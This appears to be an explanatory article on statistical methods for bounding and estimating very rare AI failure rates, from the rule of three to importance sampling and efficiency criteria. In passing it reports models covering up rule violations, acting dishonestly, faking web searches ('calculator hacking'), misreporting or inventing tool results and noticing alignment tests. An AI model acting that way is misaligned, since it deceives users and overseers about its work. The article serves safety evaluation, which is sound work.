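# Statistical efficiency criteria for claims that an AI failure is very rare

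## What a claim of rarity has to state

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure by waiting for the event to happen. Statisticians developed it to study overflowing queues, reactor accidents and large financial losses. AI developers now need it because some of the worst failures of a language model (a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time) are so rare that an ordinary test shows none. Most tests are too small to support a claim that a system fails less than once in a million uses.

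Whether a failure rate of one in a million is small depends on how often the system is used. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT in July 2025. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day. The volume has probably grown since. OpenAI (2025) reported 3 billion a month later, and according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the company now has about twice the half billion users it had then.

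Tests are much smaller than this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) graded one response in each of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. Even this very large evaluation covered fewer responses than the number of messages ChatGPT's users sent in a single minute of July 2025.

### The parts of a claim

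A complete claim states the failure, the judge, the reference distribution, the unit of use, the failure probability p, and the uncertainty in p. The judge is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The reference distribution is the population of inputs, settings and random choices to which p applies. p is the chance that one use drawn from that population ends in the stated failure, so it has no definite value unless the claim specifies both the population and the judge.

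Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show how much the probability of a failure, p, can depend on how the failure is judged. For a fixed prompt, a scoring model gives each response x a score R(x), and the response counts as a failure if R(x) is at or above a chosen threshold γ. In one example, a small story-writing model continues the opening of a children's story about a rhinoceros, and the failure is a toxic continuation. With the same model and prompt, p is about 4.4 in 100,000 when the threshold is 5 and about 29 in 100,000 when it is 3, which is more than six times as high.

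A claim of rarity has to state its unit, which is easy to lose track of. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published several rates of misbehaviour for pre-release versions of one model. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups of rule violations in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. In the same document, it reported such cover-ups in below 0.001% of "interactions" and clearly dishonest behaviour in below 0.0002% of "completions". Without knowing how many completions make up a transcript, a reader cannot rank these rates or convert them into failures per day. The rate per task can be much higher than the rate per step, since a typical run of an AI agent can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, as Williams and colleagues note. If each of 300 steps fails independently with a probability of one in a million, the whole task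 fails with a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

Williams and colleagues are unusually explicit about their reference distribution. They take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers leave out temporary chats, employees, business accounts, traffic from outside software, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They say that their rates best describe this filtered traffic. Because conversations with attached files were excluded, the rates provide very little evidence about them. Anthropic similarly warns that its cover-up rate may be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

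### Chance in the input and chance in the output

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the program normally picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. The failure probability p therefore depends on both the random choice of input and the random choice of output. The probability of failure on one fixed input c is p(c), which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the query's elicitation probability. Averaging p(c) over the reference distribution of inputs gives p.

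Two models can have the same average failure rate, p = 0.000001, when one has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each input and the other always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. Either would produce 2,500 failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. If a tester picks 100 inputs and draws 10,000 outputs for each, the result for the first model is as good as a million separate tests. For the second it is nearly worthless, because the chance that any of the 100 inputs is a bad one is about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who does find a bad input can make the second model fail at will.

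Testing one output per request can miss much of a real model's risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, written without any trick to get around the training. They first asked for one "greedy" output per request, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random outputs per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

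The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one failure in 10,000 draws. A request with p(c) of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of doing so, and neither percentage is a failure probability. The requests are also harmful by design, so the figures don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary traffic. The experiment does show that one safe answer to a dangerous request is weak evidence about the next thousand answers to the same request.

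An evaluator therefore has to say which source of randomness the test covers. Liu and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their p is a p(c) and covers only randomness in the output. Williams and colleagues draw many inputs and one output for each. This estimates the average p directly but gives almost no information about p(c) for any one input.

### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule that turns test results into a guess at p. Because the results vary from one run of the test to the next, the guess does too. The estimator's bias is the difference between the average guess, over many repetitions, and the true p. Its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method whose ranges contain the true p in at least 95% of repetitions.

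The simplest estimator is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. The evaluator runs the system on n draws from the reference distribution and divides the number of failures by n. This estimator is unbiased and has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n).

A small standard deviation is enough for ordinary quantities but not for tiny probabilities. Suppose a developer reports an estimate of 0, give or take 0.0001. The true p could then be 0, 0.000001 or 0.00009, which at 2.5 billion messages a day would mean no failures, 2,500 failures or 225,000 failures. Worse, a program that always printed 0 without running the model would have zero variance, and if the true p were 0.000001, its error would be only 0.000001.

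The error has to be measured against p itself. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, who work on safety tests for systems such as self-driving cars, write the requirement as

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ δ

where p̂ is the estimate. In words: the chance of missing p by more than a fraction ε of p must be at most δ. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the estimate has to land between half of p and one and a half times p in at least 95% of runs. The program that always prints 0 fails this test every time, since it misses by the whole of p.

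Relative error is the standard deviation of an estimator divided by the true probability. For direct sampling with n draws and failure probability p, it is √((1 − p)/(np)), which is approximately 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of failures, a million draws at a p of one in a million give one expected failure and a relative error of about 100%. The formula determines how many draws a direct test needs to reach a given relative error. The standard efficiency criteria for more sophisticated estimators, bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency, describe how relative error behaves as p shrinks.

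The term "relative error" has several meanings in the literature. Arief and colleagues use it for the variance of a single draw divided by p², which is the square of the ratio above for n = 1. By their definition, direct sampling of a one-in-a-million failure has a relative error of about a million, where the usual definition gives a thousand. Liu and colleagues use it for a measurement of relative bias, which is the distance between an estimator's average and the true probability, divided by the true probability. They calculate it from the average of their estimates, with a reference value in place of the true probability.

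The confusion has consequences. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a version of their method has a "relative error" of 1.0%: its estimates average 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, against a reference value of 1.24. A reader could take that for the precision of the method. But the standard deviation across the runs is 2.07 in 100,000, so the relative error in the usual sense is about 167%, and a single run can easily miss by more than the whole of p. The reference value is shaky too. It comes from 1,048,576 direct draws, which at that rate means 13 failures, and 13 failures carry a relative error of about 28%. Agreement to within 1% between two numbers this noisy is mostly luck. (The method has no bias at all in theory, as the same paper proves, so the distances it reports are themselves largely noise.)

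### Importance sampling

If direct sampling produces too few failures, the tester can use importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. For example, ten fair dice all show six about once in 60 million throws, which is too rare to measure in practice by throwing fair dice. The tester can instead load the dice so that each lands on six with probability 0.9 and on each other face with probability 0.02. About 35% of throws then show ten sixes. Loading the dice makes that result more likely by a known factor, so the tester counts each occurrence as (1/6 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.000000047, of a success. Multiplying this weight by 35% gives the original probability of one in 60 million. A thousand throws of the loaded dice estimate it with a relative error of about 4%.

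In general, let P(x) be the probability of an outcome x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the altered one, which statisticians call the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The tester draws x₁ to xₙ from the proposal and computes

p̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The estimate is unbiased because Q(x) cancels out. Over many draws, each x appears with frequency Q(x) and contributes h(x)P(x)/Q(x) each time, so its average contribution is h(x)P(x). Summing these contributions over every x gives the probability of failure under the original distribution. For language models, Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the proposal and reweight its answers by how likely the original model was to give them.

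The cancellation needs Q(x) to be above zero for every failure that can happen. In practice, Q(x) must also be large enough for those failures to turn up in the test. Suppose ten ones also counts as a failure, so that the true p doubles. The dice loaded towards six can produce ten ones, but with a probability of only about 1 in 10¹⁷. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because that throw would carry a huge weight if it came up. But any test that a person could run will give half the true value, and repeated runs will agree closely with one another.

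### Bounds, estimates and comparisons

The claims "below one in 100,000", "about one in a million" and "ten times rarer than in the last model" need different evidence, although they look similar.

An upper bound on p is still true if p is far lower, so a tester only has to guard against setting the bound too low. The tester can support a bound without seeing any failures, provided the test is large enough, and can use an estimator designed to err on the high side. Arief and colleagues base their method on this idea. They require only that the estimate seldom fall below p by more than a small fraction of p, and accept that it may be too high.

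A low observed frequency is not yet a bound, though. Someone who runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures has observed a rate below one in a million, in the sense that zero is below everything. Yet a system that fails once in 1,000 uses passes such a test 37% of the time. Anthropic's "below one in a million" describes what its monitoring surfaced, and the company prints no interval beside it. To read it as a bound on p, one would need to know how many transcripts the monitoring covered and how many cover-ups it misses. Williams and colleagues did better here. They wrote down in advance that they expected no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 3 in 100,000, a threshold they chose for what their audit could detect. They also say that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. (It has about a 10% chance of containing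 one.)

An estimate must be neither too high nor too low, which makes it much harder to get right than an upper bound. One of the forecasts Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but measured 35.2 after release. The estimate was too low by a factor of 21, although the absolute error was only about 0.03 percentage points. That error would not have mattered to someone who only needed to know that the rate was below one in 1,000.

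A comparison of two models is a claim about the ratio of their failure rates, which has the advantage that some errors cancel. If the judge misses 40% of failures in both the old model and the new one, both measured rates are too low but their ratio is correct. This requires the judge to miss the same share of failures in each model, and a newer model may fail in ways that are harder to spot. Both models must also be evaluated on the same reference distribution.

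A comparison of two failure rates carries the noise from both counts, and most of it comes from the rarer failure. If a developer finds 50 failures in a million tests of the old model and 5 in a million tests of the new one, the estimated failure rate is ten times lower, but a standard 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 4 to 25. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The strength of that evidence depends more on the number of flags than on the number of tasks. If Sol drew 10 flags and Astra drew 5, the interval for the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's would run from about 0.17 to 1.5, which includes the possibility of no improvement. If the counts were 200 and 100, it would run from 0.39 to 0.64.

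A tester can sometimes predict the direction of a change correctly but get the rates themselves wrong. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulations by Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But many rates hardly changed, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation's forecasts were on average no better than assuming every rate would stay the same.

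Which of two models looks safer can depend on which of the two kinds of chance is compared. When Angell and colleagues drew only a few answers to each harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 answers to each request, the order had switched. After 10,000, Llama had given harmful answers to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

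## What direct testing can support

Direct sampling requires no knowledge of how a system fails. If the trials are independent draws from the reference distribution and the judge makes no mistakes, the accuracy of the result depends only on the failure probability p and the number of trials n. A developer can therefore calculate before testing how many trials a claim will require. For a failure that happens once in a million uses, an upper bound takes about 3 million trials, and a fairly precise estimate takes about 100 million.

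### Bounds from clean tests

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out every value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million such trials at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%.

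The rule also gives the true rate at which a failure will probably appear at least once in a test of a given size. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested OpenAI's models on about 100,000 public conversations and note that a failure with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A failure during the test raises the bound but doesn't make one impossible. After k failures, the tester looks for the p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is called exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself, where the familiar "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" relies on an approximation that breaks down for small counts. (After zero failures, that formula gives an interval of zero width.)

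| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on p | Bound after 1 million trials | Trials needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.0 in a million | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 in a million | 4.7 million |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 17.0 in a million | 17.0 million |

These are one-sided bounds. Adding a lower limit requires splitting the 5% between the two ends. The range is then 0.025 to 5.6 failures per million for one failure in a million trials, and 4.8 to 18.4 for ten.

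A published rate of zero often supports a much weaker claim than it seems to. Williams and colleagues checked how often GPT-5.2 remarked in its written reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. They report a rate of 0.000% for four sets of ability tests, but none of the sets had enough runs to rule out rates above the few in a million that this figure suggests. The 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000 for the largest set, the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, which had about 3,000 runs, and 8 in 1,000 for the smallest, which had 360.

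OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the safety document it published with the model, reports results on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The model gave 0.0% unsafe answers for extremism and for non-violent crime. Williams and colleagues reprint these percentages without the number of prompts, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from them. If there were 300 prompts in a category, the bound would be 1%. In ordinary traffic after release, unsafe answers occurred 4.6 times per 100,000 responses for extremism and 11.4 times for non-violent crime. Those rates are compatible with finding no failures in a few hundred prompts.

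### Stopping early and testing again

The bounds in the table hold for a test whose length the tester fixed in advance. If the tester stops a clean run early, the result still supports a weaker bound, such as 3 in a million after a million clean trials. Extending a test because it went badly is more harmful. If p is exactly one in a million, a test of 3 million trials has a 5% chance of coming out clean. If the tester extends the test to 4.7 million trials after one failure and to 6.3 million after a second, the chance of meeting the one-in-a-million bound at one of the three stopping points is about 9%. With unlimited extensions, the system will eventually pass.

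Stopping at the first failure has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high on average. If the tester reports 1 divided by the number of trials, the average estimate is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true failure rate. When p is one in a million, that average is about 14 times the true rate, because runs that fail early produce very large estimates.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines how to test software again after it has failed a test and been repaired. Its example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software had to fail on fewer than one emergency in 1,000, with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Requiring the repaired software to pass the same test from the start disregards the earlier failure, though a regulator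 might consider this strict because it also disregards the earlier successes. Even without a repair, software that repeated the test enough times would eventually pass.

Littlewood and Wright instead count every trial since testing began. With one failure, the total has to reach about 6,635. If the software failed on the 1,000th trial, it needs about 5,635 more trials without a failure, which is more than the original test required. If it failed near the end of the original test, about 2,000 more are enough. They prefer a still stricter rule, based on the probability that the software will get through a given number of future emergencies. Under that rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the first, however late the failure came.

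For a 95% bound of one in a million, the pooled count requires 4.7 million trials in total after one failure, so a language model that fails on trial 500,000 would need 4.2 million more trials without a failure. This counts trials that the old model passed as evidence about the repaired model, which is valid only if the repair made nothing worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size. The worry is greater for a language model, because the usual repair is more training, which can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure. A cautious developer would restart the count and publish the number of attempts. If ten successive versions all have a failure probability of one in a million, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes a 3-million-trial test.

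### The price of an estimate

The relative error of direct sampling is about 1/√(np). Solving for n gives the number of trials needed for a relative error of r:

n ≈ 1/(p r²)

With p at one in a million and r at 10%, n is 100 million, which is 33 times as many trials as the bound requires. Whatever p is, a relative error of 10% requires an expected 100 failures, and one of 50% requires four. Getting an estimate within 10% of p in 95% of tests is a stricter requirement than a relative error of 10%, and it takes about 384 expected failures, or 384 million trials at this p.

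ChatGPT handled 100 million messages in about an hour in July 2025. A company that monitors its own traffic after release could therefore make an estimate this precise, provided it can afford to have every response judged. To make the same estimate before release, it would also have to generate every response.

### One output per prompt

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between trying many prompts once and trying fewer prompts many times. With m prompts and k outputs for each, the variance of the estimated average p is

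V/m + W/(mk)

where V is the variance of p(c), the failure probability for a single input c, across inputs, and W is the average of p(c)(1 − p(c)). Once the tester has fixed the total number of outputs, mk, the W term no longer changes. The V term is smallest when every output goes to a new prompt. One random output per prompt is therefore the best design for estimating the average failure rate.

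Testing each prompt once is a very poor way to learn about any particular prompt. At the 95% confidence level, one safe answer rules out only values of the failure probability p(c) above 95%. Lowering that bound to 3 in 10,000 requires 10,000 safe answers to the same prompt.

This explains why, in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B could rise from 1.6% (five of 313) with one greedy output to 74% within 10,000 random ones. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% (three requests) to only 27%. Five and three failures are too few to rank the two models, but repeated sampling showed a wide difference between them.

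A greedy answer supports even less than a random one when users get answers whose words are picked at random, because it isn't drawn from the same distribution. If 313 random answers to 313 different requests had all been safe, the tester could say that p, averaged over requests of that kind, was below 1%. The same result with greedy answers would bound only the failure rate of greedy answers.

### Deployment Simulation

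Williams and colleagues chose the design with one output per prompt for Deployment Simulation, their method of replaying old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. They pick user messages uniformly at random from an older model's traffic. An automated audit searches the new model's answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking, as the judge, counts 20 known kinds. After release, the same judge grades the new model's real traffic with the same instructions, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome.

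The study's total of 1.3 million conversations is larger than the sample behind any single forecast. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4's own traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2, so each is based on about 200,000 trials. The 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations supplied the outcomes used to check those forecasts.

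The sample size limits how rare a failure the method can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 trials produce one failure on average, with a relative error of 100% and a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. The relative error would still be 53% with 700,000 trials, and reducing it to 10% would take 20 million. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a failure at this rate would happen 12,500 times a day.

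The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the forecasts in their main analysis without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across the releases it studied, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 was 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. It adds that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues' category figures for GPT-5.4 agree with this. The median error is about 1.5, 15 of the 20 forecasts are within a factor of two of the outcome, and the worst is off by a factor of 21.

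The simulation's median error of 1.5 is about what one would get by assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, because many rates changed little between the two models. The worst error under that assumption would have been only about 5. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. For example, GPT-5.2 misreported or invented the results of its tools 65 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

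The simulation was also closer than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories where the researchers could compare them. It had been closer in eight before they corrected a mistake in those forecasts.

A confidence interval would not have caught the error in the worst forecast. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000, or about three failures in a sample of 200,000. An exact 95% interval for three failures runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, so chance can't explain the miss. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, compared the results with what had really happened, and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product. Without those differences, they calculate, the worst error would have been about 2.5. More trials in the same environment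 would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

Searching for unknown failures takes more data than counting known ones. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, this gives a detection threshold of 2.9 in 100,000, or about 20 examples on average. If a sample of the same size contained no examples of one particular failure, an auditor sure to recognise a single example could have claimed a bound of 0.43 in 100,000. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. The evidence that such an audit works comes from one case, in which an audit of replayed data would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

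AI agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that change. The researchers used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees and had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulator had access to the original code and to records of earlier tool use, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even if no failures appeared in 120,000 tasks, the test could only support an upper bound of 2.5 failures per 100,000 tasks.

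Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found an average multiplicative error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll say their sample of 100,000 can estimate rates down to 1 in 100,000. Like OpenAI's floor, this limit is 1/n, where n is the sample size, and at that rate the relative error reaches 100%.

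### The argument from software reliability

Engineers have already had this argument about aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

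They also examined a popular shortcut, in which testers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend reached the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. The shortcut has the same difficulty as plain testing, because the last bugs also cause failures only rarely.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot is much closer to this exception than to a flight computer. Testers can run thousands of conversations at once, and one failure in a million conversations is a much less demanding target than one in a billion flights. A large developer can afford three million chat replies.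 Three million one-hour agent tasks would take 342 years one after another, or 12.5 days with 10,000 copies of the agent running at once.

Direct testing becomes difficult again when the target is stricter. A failure that occurs once in a billion messages would still have happened two or three times a day on ChatGPT in July 2025. Ruling out a rate that high takes 3 billion trials without a failure, which is more than the number of messages the service received in a day at that time.

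Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but point out that the limit then becomes the trustworthiness of the test equipment and of whatever decides which outputs are correct. For a language model, the judge decides this. If it catches only 60% of failures, a clean test of n trials supports a bound of 5/n, compared with 3/n for a perfect judge. If nobody knows what share it catches, the test supports no bound. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 100,000 will also produce about 30 false alarms in a test of 3 million, and someone has to check them by hand before calling the test clean.

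### What a prior has to carry

A Bayesian can reply that developers have knowledge about a system beyond its test results. They can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and update it as results come in. Strong prior evidence should then reduce the number of trials needed.

Without such evidence, a Bayesian approach gains almost nothing. Littlewood and Wright show that if every value of p is equally likely at the start, the required test length differs from the classical one by exactly one trial. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that, for a tester with no such evidence, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. Its chance of lasting another t₀ hours is therefore 50%. Nearly the same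 rule holds for trials instead of hours. After 3 million conversations without a failure, the chance of getting through a day of 2.5 billion messages without one is about 0.1%.

They then ask what prior would be strong enough. In their example, the goal is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, after a test of only 1,000 hours. One prior that reaches this goal already puts the chance at 46% before the test begins, and the test raises it only to 50%.

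Few people can write down a complete prior for p. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars, requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

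Suppose a developer is 80% confident that p is at most one in a million and can say nothing more about p. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly one in a million and 20% just above it. Trials without failures can hardly distinguish these two values, so the developer's confidence stays at 80% however long the test is.

A prior belief that p meets a stricter target is more useful. Suppose the developer is 80% confident that p is at most one in 10 million, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most one in a million. The least favourable prior now has 80% at one in 10 million and 20% just above one in a million. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 4 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each run of n clean trials multiplies these odds by e^(0.0000009n), so the developer needs about 1.7 million trials, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. But if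 the developer starts at only 50% confidence, the same calculation requires 3.3 million, so treating a weak prior this conservatively makes the test longer than the rule of three does.

Recent work extends this caution to other quantities. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates the worst-case probability that software will get through a given number of future uses without failing, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than a bound on p. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with records that don't show for certain which kinds of failure occurred. It calculates the confidence for every possible division of the failures among those kinds and uses the lowest.

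A developer still needs a basis for the initial 80%. Littlewood and Strigini show that a record of good earlier products provides little confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who started with no knowledge of its reliability should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After four good releases, that probability is 5/6, or about 83%, and it applies only if the next release resembles the earlier ones.

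In OpenAI's figures for the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's to within a factor of about five. That could support a rough prior for a known behaviour in a similar model. Such a prior would not have been available for calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, because no earlier release had shown that behaviour.

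## The efficiency criteria and what each guarantees

Importance sampling can do in a few hundred trials what direct sampling does in 100 million, if its proposal suits the failure. Statisticians judge such an estimator by how its relative error changes as the event becomes rarer. They replace the single event with a family of events indexed by a rarity parameter, such as the height of a threshold. As the parameter approaches its limit, the probability p tends to zero, and each efficiency criterion restricts how fast the relative error may grow.

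### The tail of a normal curve

A standard normal variable Z follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let p be the chance that Z exceeds a threshold c, the rarity parameter. At c = 4.75, p is about one in a million.

An obvious proposal is the same bell curve moved to the right until its centre is at c. Half of the draws then exceed c, and a draw x has the importance weight e^(c²/2 − cx). Let Y be the result of one run: the weight if x exceeds c, and zero otherwise. The average of Y is p. The average of Y², which statisticians call the second moment, is

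E[Y²] = e^(c²) · P(Z > 2c)

Squaring Y gives two copies of the weight. One copy converts an average over the proposal into an average over the original curve. The other multiplies the original curve by e^(c²/2 − cx), which gives a bell curve centred at −c with total area e^(c²). A variable centred at −c exceeds c only when it is more than 2c above its mean.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the ratio m = E[Y²]/p². One run has a squared relative error of m − 1, and the average of n runs has (m − 1)/n, so a relative error of r takes

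n = (m − 1)/r²

runs. In direct sampling, Y is always 0 or 1, so E[Y²] is p and m is 1/p. For the shifted curve at c = 4.75, m is only 6.4.

| c | p | Direct draws for 10% relative error | Draws from the shifted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | one in a thousand | 100,000 | 350 |
| 4.75 | one in a million | 98 million | 540 |
| 6.00 | one in a billion | 101 billion | 690 |
| 7.03 | one in a trillion | 97 trillion | 810 |

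The last column still rises slowly. For large t, P(Z > t) is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Substituting this into the formula for m cancels the exponential terms and leaves c√(2π)/2, or about 1.25c. *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas* (Nagaraj, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the same example and states that the ratio grows like c², but direct calculation gives 1.25c for a proposal whose standard deviation stays at 1. Either way, the relative error grows without limit, though very slowly.

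### From bounded error to logarithmic efficiency

The definitions come mainly from *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, 2010). They apply to any nonnegative estimator Y with mean p and standard deviation σ in a single run.

An estimator has bounded relative error if σ/p stays below some constant B however small p becomes. B²/r² runs are then enough to achieve a relative error of r for every event in the family. Such an estimator also meets the requirement of Arief and colleagues that the estimate should seldom miss p by more than a fraction ε of p. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of such a miss after n runs is at most B²/(nε²). So 80B² runs are enough for the estimate to fall within 50% of p in at least 95% of tests. For the shifted curve at c = 4.75, where σ²/p² is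 5.4, that is about 430 runs.

Nakayama and Tuffin (2023) prove in *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts* that if the estimators of two quantities both have bounded relative error, so does the estimator of their ratio. A developer who claims that a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one needs an estimator with bounded relative error for each model.

Vanishing relative error is a stronger criterion, which requires σ/p to tend to zero, so that eventually a single run is enough. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that the sampling scheme must then approach the ideal proposal, which produces only failures, in their natural proportions. This is possible for the normal tail. Nagaraj and colleagues replace the shifted bell curve with an exponential distribution that starts at the edge of the rare region, so that in one dimension every draw exceeds c. If the exponential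 has rate c, a single draw has a relative error of about 8% at c = 4.75, and this error shrinks as c grows.

Often nobody can find an estimator this good. Logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic optimality, asks for less:

ln E[Y²] / ln p → 2 as p → 0

The second moment cannot be smaller than p², so 2 is the best possible limit. Direct sampling has a limit of 1. The limit is 2 exactly when, for every δ > 0, the ratio m is smaller than (1/p)^δ once p is small enough. The number of runs then grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p, but the criterion gives no bound on how small p must be before this holds. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that in queueing and finance the best available estimators often meet only this standard, typically because their designers used large-deviations theory to choose the proposal.

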